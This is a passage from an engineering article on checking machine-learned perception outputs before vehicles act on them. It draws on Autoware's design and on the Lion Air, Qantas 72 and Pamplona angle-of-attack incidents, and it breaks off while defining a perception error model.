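# Treating machine-learned perception outputs as untrusted sensor data

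## Learned perception and the controllers that act on it

A learned perception module is software, trained on data, that turns signals from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into descriptions of the surroundings, such as the position of a pedestrian or the speed of a lorry. Automated cars, drones and mobile robots depend on these modules because hand-written rules work poorly on raw images. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), there is no other way to do some tasks, such as finding pedestrians in colour images. The module sends its descriptions to a controller, the software that steers and brakes, which usually has no other way to detect what is on the road.

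Treating perception outputs as untrusted sensor data means letting the controller act on them only after a check. Aviation adopted this rule for ordinary sensors after accidents in which flight computers acted on false values that carried no fault flag. The concern here is accidental error from causes such as poor light, an unusual object or a gap in the training data. Deliberate attacks, such as markings painted on a road to deceive a network, are a separate problem, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that they are likely to defeat general-purpose checks.

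### From the camera to the brakes

Most automated driving systems divide the work of driving among modules. *MoDitector* (2025), a study of how to test such systems, lists four of them: perception, prediction, planning and control. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because it has public documentation for each module.

In Autoware's camera-only configuration, one neural network processes each set of images from six cameras and produces detections. Each detection gives one object's class, position and size at one moment, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the software keeps every camera detection that scores at least 0.2, while the default lidar network has a threshold of 0.35. The designers planned a stricter threshold for camera-only detection to limit the effect of false objects,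 but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

The detections then reach a tracker, which links them over time into tracks, one for each object. The tracker predicts where its existing tracks should be now, matches the new detections to them, updates the tracks that found a match, deletes old ones and opens new ones. It also gives each object an identifier and estimates its velocity. A timer publishes the result ten times a second. If a detector's result is missing, the timer still publishes, using the object's predicted position. This is sensible because a dropped frame should not remove a pedestrian from the list, but it also means that a complete list published on time doesn't prove that any sensor has just detected the objects on it.

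A single image does not show an object's velocity. In the driving agent of *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the tracker approximates an object's speed from the centres of its last two bounding boxes (the boxes that the detector draws around objects). This simple method turns a small error in position into a large error in speed. At ten frames a second, a box that jumps 30 centimetres between frames adds 3 metres per second to the estimated speed. Trackers that average over more frames damp such jumps but respond more slowly when the object actually changes speed.

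Next, a prediction module extends each track into the future. By default, Autoware does this along the lanes of a stored map, though it also offers a "diffusion planner" that takes the tracks directly. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) then divides planning into three stages: choosing a route to the destination, choosing a manoeuvre, and producing a trajectory that the vehicle can physically follow. In the example of the pedestrian in the lane, the planner inserts a stop point into the trajectory a set distance before the pedestrian, and the control module converts the new trajectory into braking.

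ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* explains that the component that inserts the stop point cancels the stop if it would require very strong deceleration, because its designers did not intend it for emergencies. A different component handles emergency braking. TIER IV's *autoware autonomous emergency braking* documents one that can take its obstacles from the lidar's point cloud, the predicted objects, or both. An emergency brake that uses only the predicted objects inherits every error of the perception module that produced them.

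Some systems have no such sequence. *MoDitector* gives Openpilot as an example of an end-to-end design, in which a single network takes in sensor data and outputs control commands. Such a design need not produce a list of objects, which most of the checks that follow require.

### What one output record contains

Autoware's public interface defines the record for one recognised object. The table shows that record's fields next to the conditions that ROS Index lists for a stop.

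| Field | Content | Use in the decision to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label for the object | Not among the listed conditions |
| Existence probability | How likely it is that the object exists | Not among the listed conditions |
| Classification | Type of object, with a confidence level | Selects the types for which the car stops; unknown objects have their own lateral margin |
| Position, heading and shape | Where the object is, which way it faces, its dimensions | Lateral distance from the car's path; whether the object is crossing |
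| Velocity and acceleration | Current motion | Speed determines whether the planner uses the object's present position or the point where it would come to rest |
| Predicted paths | Likely future positions | Time between the car's and the object's arrival in the same area |

The second row is surprising because the listed conditions treat a pedestrian with a low existence probability the same as one with a high probability, once both have passed the detector and tracker. Those earlier stages use the probability to discard low-scoring detections and decide which tracks to maintain.

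A record can also contain a field whose value is unreliable. ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, has a message format called *Object* that includes velocity and acceleration fields in every record. According to its comments, an object seen in only one frame has a valid position and shape and nothing more. The motion fields become meaningful only once the object is tracked, but a program that reads them before then still receives correctly formatted numbers.

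### The four basic errors

A missed detection occurs when the module fails to report a real object. In the example, the planner receives data showing an empty lane, so the car keeps its speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how serious an error is by how much braking or steering it would demand. In one case from the nuScenes collection of recorded drives, the detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which is the top of the scale and roughly the acceleration of gravity. A lane change would have required only about 0.5, but the car will do neither unless another component detects the vehicle.

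In a false detection, the module reports an object that is not there, sometimes called a ghost, and the car may brake or swerve for it. The same work describes a ghost that persisted for 24 frames. The braking it called for was moderate in each frame, at 1.46 metres per second squared, yet it received the highest score on a measure that adds up the disruption over time. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, treat false detections as a matter of comfort rather than safety. That is reasonable for light braking but harder to accept for an emergency stop on a motorway, which Ferreira and colleagues give as a case where braking itself may be unsafe.

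The module may also detect the object but give it the wrong class. In an example from Simon Burton of Bosch, in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), a network rates part of an image 83% likely to be a pedestrian, then in the next, almost identical frame rates the same object 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign. The effect of such an error depends on the planner's rules for each class. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the list of labels that Autoware's detectors can assign, includes one for things that a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf. If a detector gives a solid object that label and the planner does not stop for the class, the car can drive into the object even though it has recorded the object's position and speed correctly.

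Errors of position or speed leave the object in the list but give it the wrong location or motion. Buerkle and colleagues say that errors typically matter at about 1 metre or about 3 metres per second, though no threshold holds for every situation. An error of a metre can place a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement, and 3 metres per second is the typical difference between a pedestrian who stands still and one who moves. The direction of the error also matters, because an object that appears nearer than it is makes the car more cautious, whereas one that appears farther away can make it brake too late. For this reason, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates how often perception errors become vehicle failures, groups speed and distance errors that make a dangerous scene look safe with missed detections, and those that make a safe scene look dangerous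 with false detections.

The same perception error can be harmless or fatal depending on where it occurs. *The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a perception component is safe, notes that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be benign. It therefore defines error patterns by distance, such as all misses within 20 metres. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a module mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the vehicle's behaviour. The number of wrong outputs is thus a poor measure of danger, and checks have to be strictest where an error would change what the vehicle does.

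### What "untrusted" means

In this engineering sense, an output is untrusted if it may be wrong without warning. It is evidence about the world and must pass a check before it can control an actuator, such as the brakes, the steering or a motor. Even a good module can produce untrusted outputs. If a module is right 999 times in 1,000 but nothing distinguishes the wrong output from the others, all its outputs are untrusted. At ten outputs a second, such a module makes an error every 100 seconds on average.

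Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" among the component's non-goals and leaves it to those who build on the platform to pursue it. Ferreira and colleagues point out, however, that traditional safety monitors often checked the controller's decisions but assumed that its picture of the surroundings was correct.

A system can trust some parts of a detector's output and not others. Autoware's tracker has settings for each detector that determine whether its detections may open new tracks, and whether the tracker may rely on their existence probability, size, class and orientation. For example, a detector that only groups neighbouring lidar points may open a track, but the tracker ignores its estimates of size and orientation. The camera-only detector may also open tracks, and the tracker does rely on its existence probability. An engineer chooses these settings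 in advance for each type of detector, and they do not change when a normally reliable detector produces bad output, so some check has to run while the vehicle is moving.

### Checks, monitors and fallbacks

The evidence for such a check can come from the module itself, from time and physics, or from other sensors.

The check that requires the least computation, almost none, is to drop any output to which the perception module assigns a confidence score below a threshold. However, neural networks can assign high scores to wrong answers, so a high score does not guarantee that an output is correct.

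Real objects move continuously, so recent history and physics provide a second kind of evidence. Burton gives the case of a pedestrian in the centre of an image, who should still be visible in an image taken milliseconds later. A plausibility check tests whether an output is consistent with physics, recent history or another source. The stopping component in the example already includes a simple measure of this kind. If the nearest obstacle vanishes from the list, the planner keeps it for a set time in case perception has missed it only briefly. This delay protects the pedestrian during a brief miss, but it can also keep a false obstacle in the list for the same length of time.

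A system can also check the module's output against another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe one system that compares a camera network's output with the geometry of lidar points, and another that uses a second camera to look for objects the first missed. They consider such comparisons powerful for checking geometry but of little use for checking class. A simple distance measurement can establish that something solid is there, but not that it is a child.

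Missed detections are the hardest case for any of these checks, because an object that the module never reported has no record or confidence score to examine. Earlier detections help if the module detected the object a moment ago, but evidence of an object it has never detected has to come from elsewhere. Buerkle and colleagues therefore use a redundant sensor source to check for both missed and false detections.

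A monitor is the component that carries out such checks during operation and flags or overrides the output it watches. It should be simple enough for engineers to establish that it works. However, Buerkle and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor less complex than the system it watches can find only some of that system's errors. A monitor also raises false alarms, and each one reduces availability, the share of time in which the vehicle can do its job.

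An alarm is of little use without a fallback, the action that the system takes once it no longer trusts an output. Ferreira and colleagues find that most studies of monitors cover the alarm but not the fallback. The usual textbook answer is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect module, but such a controller is hard to build for a vehicle that relies on cameras. Designers therefore tend to have the system hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when there are only seconds to react, or trigger emergency braking, which may be unsafe on a fast road. Buerkle and colleagues propose a milder response, in which the planner continues but assumes the worst case for the doubtful quantity, such as the highest plausible speed of an approaching car. The system could also fall back on a more general label, such as "vehicle" when the network's output alternates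 between "car" and "truck".

### Redundancy and voting

A channel is one complete path from sensor to output. Redundancy means having more than one channel, so that the controller still has a usable picture if one fails. Sensor fusion combines several sensors or channels into a single picture. Voting is a rule for settling disagreements among channels, such as accepting the result that two out of three produce. Burton recommends channels that differ in kind, such as radar beside a camera and conventional algorithms beside learned ones, so that one may compensate for another's weaknesses.

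Combining perception channels works only to the extent that the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several channels fail at once for the same reason, such as when two cameras face the same low sun or two networks were trained on data that lacked the same kind of vehicle. A vote among such channels can produce a unanimous wrong answer. Using channels that differ more in kind reduces this risk, but Buerkle and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can make sufficiently different channels equally good. They report that the weakest channel often determines the whole system's performance.

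## What aircraft failures showed about faulty sensor inputs

Between 2008 and 2018, false sensor values put three airliners into dives that their pilots had not commanded. In each case the false value was the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. To prevent stalls, many airliners have software that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high. If the measurement is wrong, this software can force an aircraft that is flying normally into a dive.

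The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how the Airbus A321 measures and uses its angle of attack. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft turn with the airflow, and an encoder converts their rotation into an electrical signal. An air data unit calculates the angle of attack from that signal and sends it to the flight control computers, which have no other source for this value. The computers command the control surfaces, including the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

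### Lion Air 610: one sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, the sensor MCAS was using was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were in danger of stalling, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. World of Aviation (2019) reported that all 181 passengers and eight crew died.

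Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the crash. Its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) begins its explanation of the loss of control with MCAS's reliance on the faulty sensor as its only source of data. The aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, after the faulty sensor was installed, but the defect entry after that flight was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault.

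An error of 21 degrees is easy to detect if anything else measures the same angle. With one input, the software can only check whether the value is within the range the sensor can report. A single input therefore needs a cross-check before it can move a control surface, and the 737 MAX already had the second sensor required for that check.

In a statement on the final report, Boeing said the redesigned MCAS would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous angle, and would never command more than the pilots could override with the control column. Only the first change checks the data. The other two limit the damage from a false value that passes this check, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way.

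When two sensors disagree, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. The redesigned MCAS stays off in that case, which is reasonable because the aircraft can do without it for the rest of the flight. A function that has to keep working needs a way to decide which source to use, so Airbus fitted three angle-of-attack sensors to its fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

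### Qantas 72: three sensors and a filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send spikes, brief values far from the true ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), shows how a software filter designed to remove false values let one through.

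Each unit sends every value with a label identifying the quantity and a status showing whether the value is valid. The flight control computers ignore values marked invalid. On this flight, unit 1 marked almost all of its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but it marked its air data, including the spikes in angle of attack, as valid. The computers therefore had only their own checks to reject the spikes.

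The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one angle differed from the median (the middle value of the three) by more than a threshold for longer than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. For most quantities, they also used the median to fly the aircraft, so a single wild value had no influence.

Airbus's computers calculated the angle of attack from the average of sensors 1 and 2, rather than the median of all three, because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the aircraft, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the median wrong too. But a wild value from one sensor counts for half of an average, so Airbus added a filter. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers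 used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings.

According to Airbus, the aircraft could rely on a remembered angle for at most 1.2 seconds during rapid manoeuvres. The computers therefore had to obtain a fresh value after that time. They averaged sensors 1 and 2, without comparing the result with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump, and then returned to normal operation. If a second spike was present when they took the average, they treated it as valid.

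Airbus used simulations to find a sequence of values that reproduced the elevator movement in the flight recorder data. The table shows that sequence, with times measured from the start of the first spike.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Angle that the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | Correct, 2.3° | 2.3°, the average of sensors 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | First spike begins | 2.3°, from memory |
| Before 1.0 s | First spike ends, too early for the computers to reject the unit | 2.3°, from memory |
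| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |
| About 3.0 s | Correct | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

Two protective functions responded to the 26-degree value. One guards against stalling and commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. The other compensates for the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and added 6 degrees. The total of 10 degrees was close to the most they could command together, and for about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

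Two features that normally make the system safer contributed to this result. The computers limit how fast the angle can change, which protects them against sudden jumps. They did not apply this limit to the first value after the memory period but did apply it afterwards, so the false angle took more than a second to fade once the spike had ended. Averaging also reduced the spike from a raw value of 50.6 degrees to below 30 degrees. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the dive would have been weaker.

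The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

The redundant computers did not prevent this second dive. The A330 has three primary flight control computers, each with one channel that calculates commands and another that repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification. Because the channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, their values for the angle briefly differed during the first dive, and the aircraft recorded faults in the computers. Control passed to another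 computer, which ran the same algorithm on the same data and commanded the second dive. The system dropped to the simpler mode only after further faults. Using separate teams protects against programming mistakes, but here both teams had correctly implemented a flawed design.

#### Why nobody had found the gap

The ATSB concluded that the spikes probably arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, so a spike may be a correct value for a different quantity. The unit's built-in tests included a range check, but it ran before the labelling step. Even a later check would have missed the angle-of-attack spikes, because they were within the unit's allowed range. The investigators never established what triggered the fault. They found most possible triggers unlikely, but could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

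Operators had recorded this fault only three times in more than 128 million hours of operating that type of unit. One of the other occasions, in September 2006, involved the same unit in the same aircraft and produced false stall warnings over 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. On Flight 72, almost two minutes passed between the first recorded angle-of-attack spike and the first dive, and the computers filtered out every spike in that time. The filter handled sudden steps, steady drifts and single spikes, and failed only when a second spike coincided with the end of the memory period.

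Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is a rate below 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, within the range that certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity. A good service record could not have revealed the gap because the combination that exposed it had not yet occurred.

Airbus had designed the filter to fix an earlier problem. It had started with the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no memory period. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the memory period. In its safety assessment of the new design, Airbus considered spikes and drifts from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with any failure of one unit. The manufacturer's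 analysis of the unit did not list repeated spikes as a way it could fail, so Airbus had no particular reason to test for them.

A filter thus has its own failure modes, which can be harder to find than the sensor's because they depend on timing and the filter's internal state. The ATSB advised designers to consider the effects of different inputs in each operating mode, particularly during transitions between modes. Doing so would probably have exposed the problem, which occurred in the transition from the remembered value back to live data. The advice also applies to filters in road vehicles, such as the planner described earlier that keeps a vanished obstacle for a set time, or the one-second braking delay in the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

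The investigators listed several plausibility checks that, in hindsight, would have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The computers could have limited the rate of change of each sensor's value before averaging, checked each value's range, or compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB also cautioned that every addition makes the software more complex and can introduce errors, as had happened in 1991.

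#### The redesign

The crew of flight 72 had no procedure for switching off a unit that behaved in this way, and no message indicating that its air data were faulty. Airbus's first response was to give pilots such a procedure. When the fault occurred again on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

The new software followed in 2009. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the computers still use the average of sensors 1 and 2 but no longer use the 1.2-second memory. Additional checks monitor whether the three angles are consistent. If one is inconsistent or oscillates, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

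The old filter judged each spike separately, so a unit with an intermittent fault stayed in the average if it behaved correctly between spikes. The new filter also considers the unit's recent record and does not readmit the unit after excluding it. As a result, a temporary disturbance can now leave the aircraft without one of its three sources for hours. This is a reasonable tradeoff on an airliner with two other sources, provided that both are correct.

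### Pamplona: two sensors frozen together

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in rain, bound for Munich with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, the vanes of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze in place, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

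The flight recorder shows sensor 1 at a constant 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at a constant 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives 4.5 degrees for both. These values agreed with each other and are normal for a climbing aircraft. Sensor 3 continued to work.

#### How a constant value became dangerous

The false angle did no harm at first because it was below the threshold at which the stall protection activates. That threshold falls as the aircraft's speed rises relative to the speed of sound, so it came down towards the frozen value as the A321 climbed and accelerated. The pilots saw the warning band on the speed display rise unusually fast, and the co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft gain speed. Gaining speed is a sensible response to a real risk of stalling, but it also lowers the threshold.

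By the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the angle the computers had calculated. With the autopilot on, the protection would have activated only at an angle one degree above the threshold, but in manual flight it activated at once and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower than before.

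The computers on the A321 compare each angle-of-attack reading with the mean of all three and reject a sensor whose reading differs from the mean by more than a threshold. This can reject a correct sensor if the other two share an error. If two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees while the third correctly reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5 degrees, which is one degree from each false reading and two degrees from the true one. When two sensors give the same wrong reading, the correct reading is always twice as far from the mean as theirs, so it crosses the threshold first.

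The BFU found that the computers rejected unit 3 near Pamplona, about a minute after the co-pilot had switched off the autopilot and too late to have caused the dive. Until then, they had compared unit 3's angle with the others but had not used it to fly the aircraft, because the A321 calculates its commands from units 1 and 2 unless it has rejected one of them. The comparison therefore failed twice, first by accepting two false values because they agreed and then by rejecting the only correct source.

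#### How the crew recovered

After levelling off, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft from descending again. The autopilots would not engage. The crew checked that the airspeed was correct and searched their handbook, which had no procedure for the situation. They reset two of the flight computers, but that did not help either.

Meanwhile, the aircraft had automatically sent the three angle-of-attack values to the airline's technicians. They suggested that the crew look at the values and, if necessary, switch off unit 3, the unit shown on the aircraft's fault display. The crew did so, but this was the unit with the working sensor, and nothing changed, so they switched it back on. About a quarter of an hour later, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and then that switching off unit 2 might be enough. When the crew did this,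 55 minutes after the dive had begun, the flight control system changed to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The commander could release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at its destination.

The recovery worked by disabling the function that acted on the false measurement, and did not require finding a correct one. The crew and technicians could work this out because they had time, an aircraft that stayed controllable with constant effort, and someone on the ground who could study the data. A driver who takes over a car has none of these, so the system has to make the equivalent change without help.

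A check on each sensor's own history might also have exposed the fault. The false angle stayed constant for about an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, dived and levelled off, and a working vane would have moved. Such a check can find the same fault in both sensors, so it does not need them to fail independently.

A month after the incident, Airbus told operators of its A320 family to switch off two of the three units if the protection activated in this way, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory in an emergency directive. Airbus issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340. EASA's later *AD 2015-0087* (2015) superseded the emergency directive and covers replacing the sensors.

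#### The assumption behind the vote

Airbus had known since the design of the A320 that two wrong sensors could override a correct third. Its safety assessment for the A330 and A340 identified this case and, according to the ATSB, put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Under certification guidance, designers need not treat an event that rare as possible.

Such a low figure is easy to reach if the failures are independent, because the probability of both is then the product of two small numbers. But water and cold can make both sensors fail together. The A321's two sensors froze within about a minute of each other. In November 2008, the month after the Qantas accident, an A320 crashed off Perpignan in France with two jammed angle-of-attack sensors. AINonline's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that French investigators attributed the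 crash mainly to the pilots' improvised procedures during a test flight. The sensors had jammed because technicians rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and the water inside them froze at altitude.

The assessment for the A330 and A340 used failure rates from the manufacturers of the air data units. A low failure rate for each unit gives little information about how often rain or rinse water will reach two vanes on the same aircraft. A vote among three sensors protects against one faulty sensor. A designer who claims that it also makes two faults negligible has to show that nothing the sensors share, including their type, maintenance and the weather, is likely to disable two of them at once.

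## How learned perception errors differ from sensor faults

The engineers who designed the A330's angle-of-attack filter worked from a list of ways an air data unit could fail, and that list did not include repeated spikes. Such a list can at least be short for a conventional sensor, because six models cover most of its faults. Each model relates the reading y at time t to the true value x, where n is the sensor's ordinary noise.

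| Fault | Reading | Example | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b + n(t) | The Lion Air sensor, wrong by about 21 degrees | Comparison with a second sensor |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + d·t + n(t) | A gyroscope whose zero point shifts as it warms up | The same comparison over a longer time |
| Stuck value | y(t) = c | The frozen vanes near Pamplona | Lack of change while the vehicle manoeuvres |
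| Spike | y(t) = x(t) + s + n(t), for isolated readings | The false angles on Qantas 72 | A limit on the rate of change |
| Excess noise | y(t) = x(t) + k·n(t), with k > 1 | A loose connector | The scatter of recent readings |
| Dropout | No y(t) | A cut cable | A time limit for the next reading |

Sensor faults are manageable because each usually has a physical cause, such as ice or a broken wire, that leaves a recognisable pattern in the readings. Manufacturers can also measure how often they occur. If a type of sensor has failed ten times in ten million hours of use, its failure rate is one per million hours, which a designer can use in a safety calculation. Many sensors can also test themselves. Some accelerometers, for example, apply a known electrical force to their moving mass and compare the reading with the expected one.

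Physical faults in cameras, radars and lidars also cause errors in a perception module's output. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) lists faults from experiments with roadside sensors in Germany. The air blast from passing vehicles can turn a sensor so that it reports objects at the wrong angle. A defective component can add thermal noise and produce false detections, and dirt on the sensor can cause missed detections. But a badly chosen detection threshold can also cause false or missed detections, even when the sensor is clean and working, so an engineer cannot tell from a rise in missed detections alone whether to clean the sensor or change the software.

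### Errors that depend on the scene

A learned perception module can make an error while all its parts work as designed. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning the design cannot cope with the situation. An unusual vehicle or a half-hidden cyclist may cause such an error.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how often this happens with CenterPoint, a lidar detector. They used 150 scenes from nuScenes and considered the area up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 frames, or 15.25%. They counted a miss when there was no detection of the right class within 3 metres, so the figure includes objects that the detector found but misplaced or misclassified. The area includes neighbouring lanes, where a miss may not matter. In two other groups of nuScenes scenes, the detector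 missed road users in 13.5% and 16.4% of frames.

A failure rate per hour depends on the route as much as on the detector, so data from ten million kilometres of driving in dry weather does not establish the error rate in snow.

Conventional sensors also depend on their surroundings. The vanes near Pamplona froze because of water and cold, not because they were worn out. But an engineer can list the conditions that affect a vane, such as temperature, moisture and vibration, and reproduce them in a test chamber, while nobody has a comparable list of everything that can appear in front of a camera.

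Self-tests have the same limitation. A module can process a stored image with a known answer, which confirms that the computer and the network are intact but not that the network is right about the current scene. Yatbaz and colleagues tried to detect the network's errors with a monitor that examines its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, over several frames. They measured how often the monitor gives a higher alarm value to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best version scored 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it would also raise an alarm on about 76% of the frames without one, which is far too many for a car that brakes at each alarm.

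### Errors that persist

Averaging is the usual remedy for noise. Suppose that the error in an object's position has a standard deviation of 1 metre in each frame. If the errors are independent, the average of ten frames has a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation for N frames is

√((1 + (N − 1)·ρ) / N) metres.

Learned errors tend to be correlated across frames because consecutive images are nearly identical. If the shape of a lorry leads a network to misjudge its distance in one frame, the same shape is there in the next. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten frames reduces a 1-metre error only to 0.91 metres, and no number of frames can reduce it below 0.89 metres.

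Persistence matters even more for missed detections. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row starting at a given frame would be 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If the overall rate were still 10% but each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

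Some learned errors are brief. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, compensates for "detector flicker", in which an object stays visible but its score briefly falls below the threshold. Motion blur, partial occlusion or a change in lighting can cause this. *Albireo* keeps an object that was recently detected with high confidence through up to two consecutive misses, a limit that prevents the object's estimated position from drifting too far. This is enough for flicker but would not help with the vehicle described earlier, which a detector missed for 38 frames.

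*TRIM* provides some indirect evidence of longer misses. One version of the monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected those in the current frame, with scores of 0.697 and 0.692. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to this result, but they did not measure how long each miss lasted.

Like learned perception errors, classical sensor faults such as a bias or a stuck value can persist, and averaging does not remove them. A biased sensor usually stays biased until someone repairs it, so the redesigned A330 software can reasonably exclude a suspect unit for the rest of the flight. A learned error, however, may end when the scene changes. Excluding the perception module for the rest of the journey would then discard a source that works again a few seconds later, but readmitting it would allow the same error the next time a similar scene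 appears.

### Errors without a fault flag

Missed detections differ more clearly from conventional sensor faults than wrong detections do. A missed detection leaves no record to check, whereas even a false angle-of-attack reading is a number that a computer can compare with another. Wrong detections arrive on time, in the right format and with ordinary-looking values, but the mislabelled angle-of-attack readings on Qantas 72 and the frozen ones near Pamplona were equally well formed.

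Learned errors can also change the class assigned to an object, as in Burton's example of a pedestrian who was classified as a road sign in the next frame. An engineer can limit how large an angle may be or how fast it may change, but the difference between a pedestrian and a road sign can't be measured in degrees or metres. Checking an object's class requires rules about which changes are possible, or a second source that can also recognise classes. The mislabelling on Qantas 72 also changed what a value meant, but a numerical limit could still have caught it.

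### Errors that a spare copy repeats

A second copy of a sensor helps because the two usually break at different times. But two computers that run the same network on the same image produce the same detections, apart from small rounding differences, so the second computer protects against a failed processor but repeats every error that comes from the network's training.

Giving the second copy of the network its own camera makes its input slightly different, so it may detect an object whose score was close to the threshold. A separate camera is unlikely to help if the network never learned to recognise the object. Redundant hardware can also fail together, so the difference is one of degree. Two vanes of the same type froze on the A321, and a second computer on Qantas 72 repeated the first one's dive. But the vanes failed together only in unusual conditions, whereas identical networks with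 identical inputs normally fail together.

### Perception error models

A perception error model statistically describes a perception module's errors for use in simulation. It takes the true positions of the surrounding objects and returns what the module would probably have reported, so engineers don't have to simulate realistic camera images and lidar points. Simulating those takes a lot of computing power and can be inaccurate.

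Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the perceived world W′ as the true world W plus an error E, and the vehicle's response R as the result of its driving policy DP:

W′ = W + E

R = DP(W + E)

To measure E, they ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the human annotations. They then sorted the results by condition. Each condition combines one of four levels of visibility with the object's position on a grid around the car. The grid is divided into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres wide.

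For each condition, the model has two parts. The first is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The states here are "missed" (0) and "detected" (1), and the chain needs two probabilities:

a₀₁ = transitions from missed to detected / all transitions from missed

a₁₀ = transitions from detected to missed / all transitions from detected

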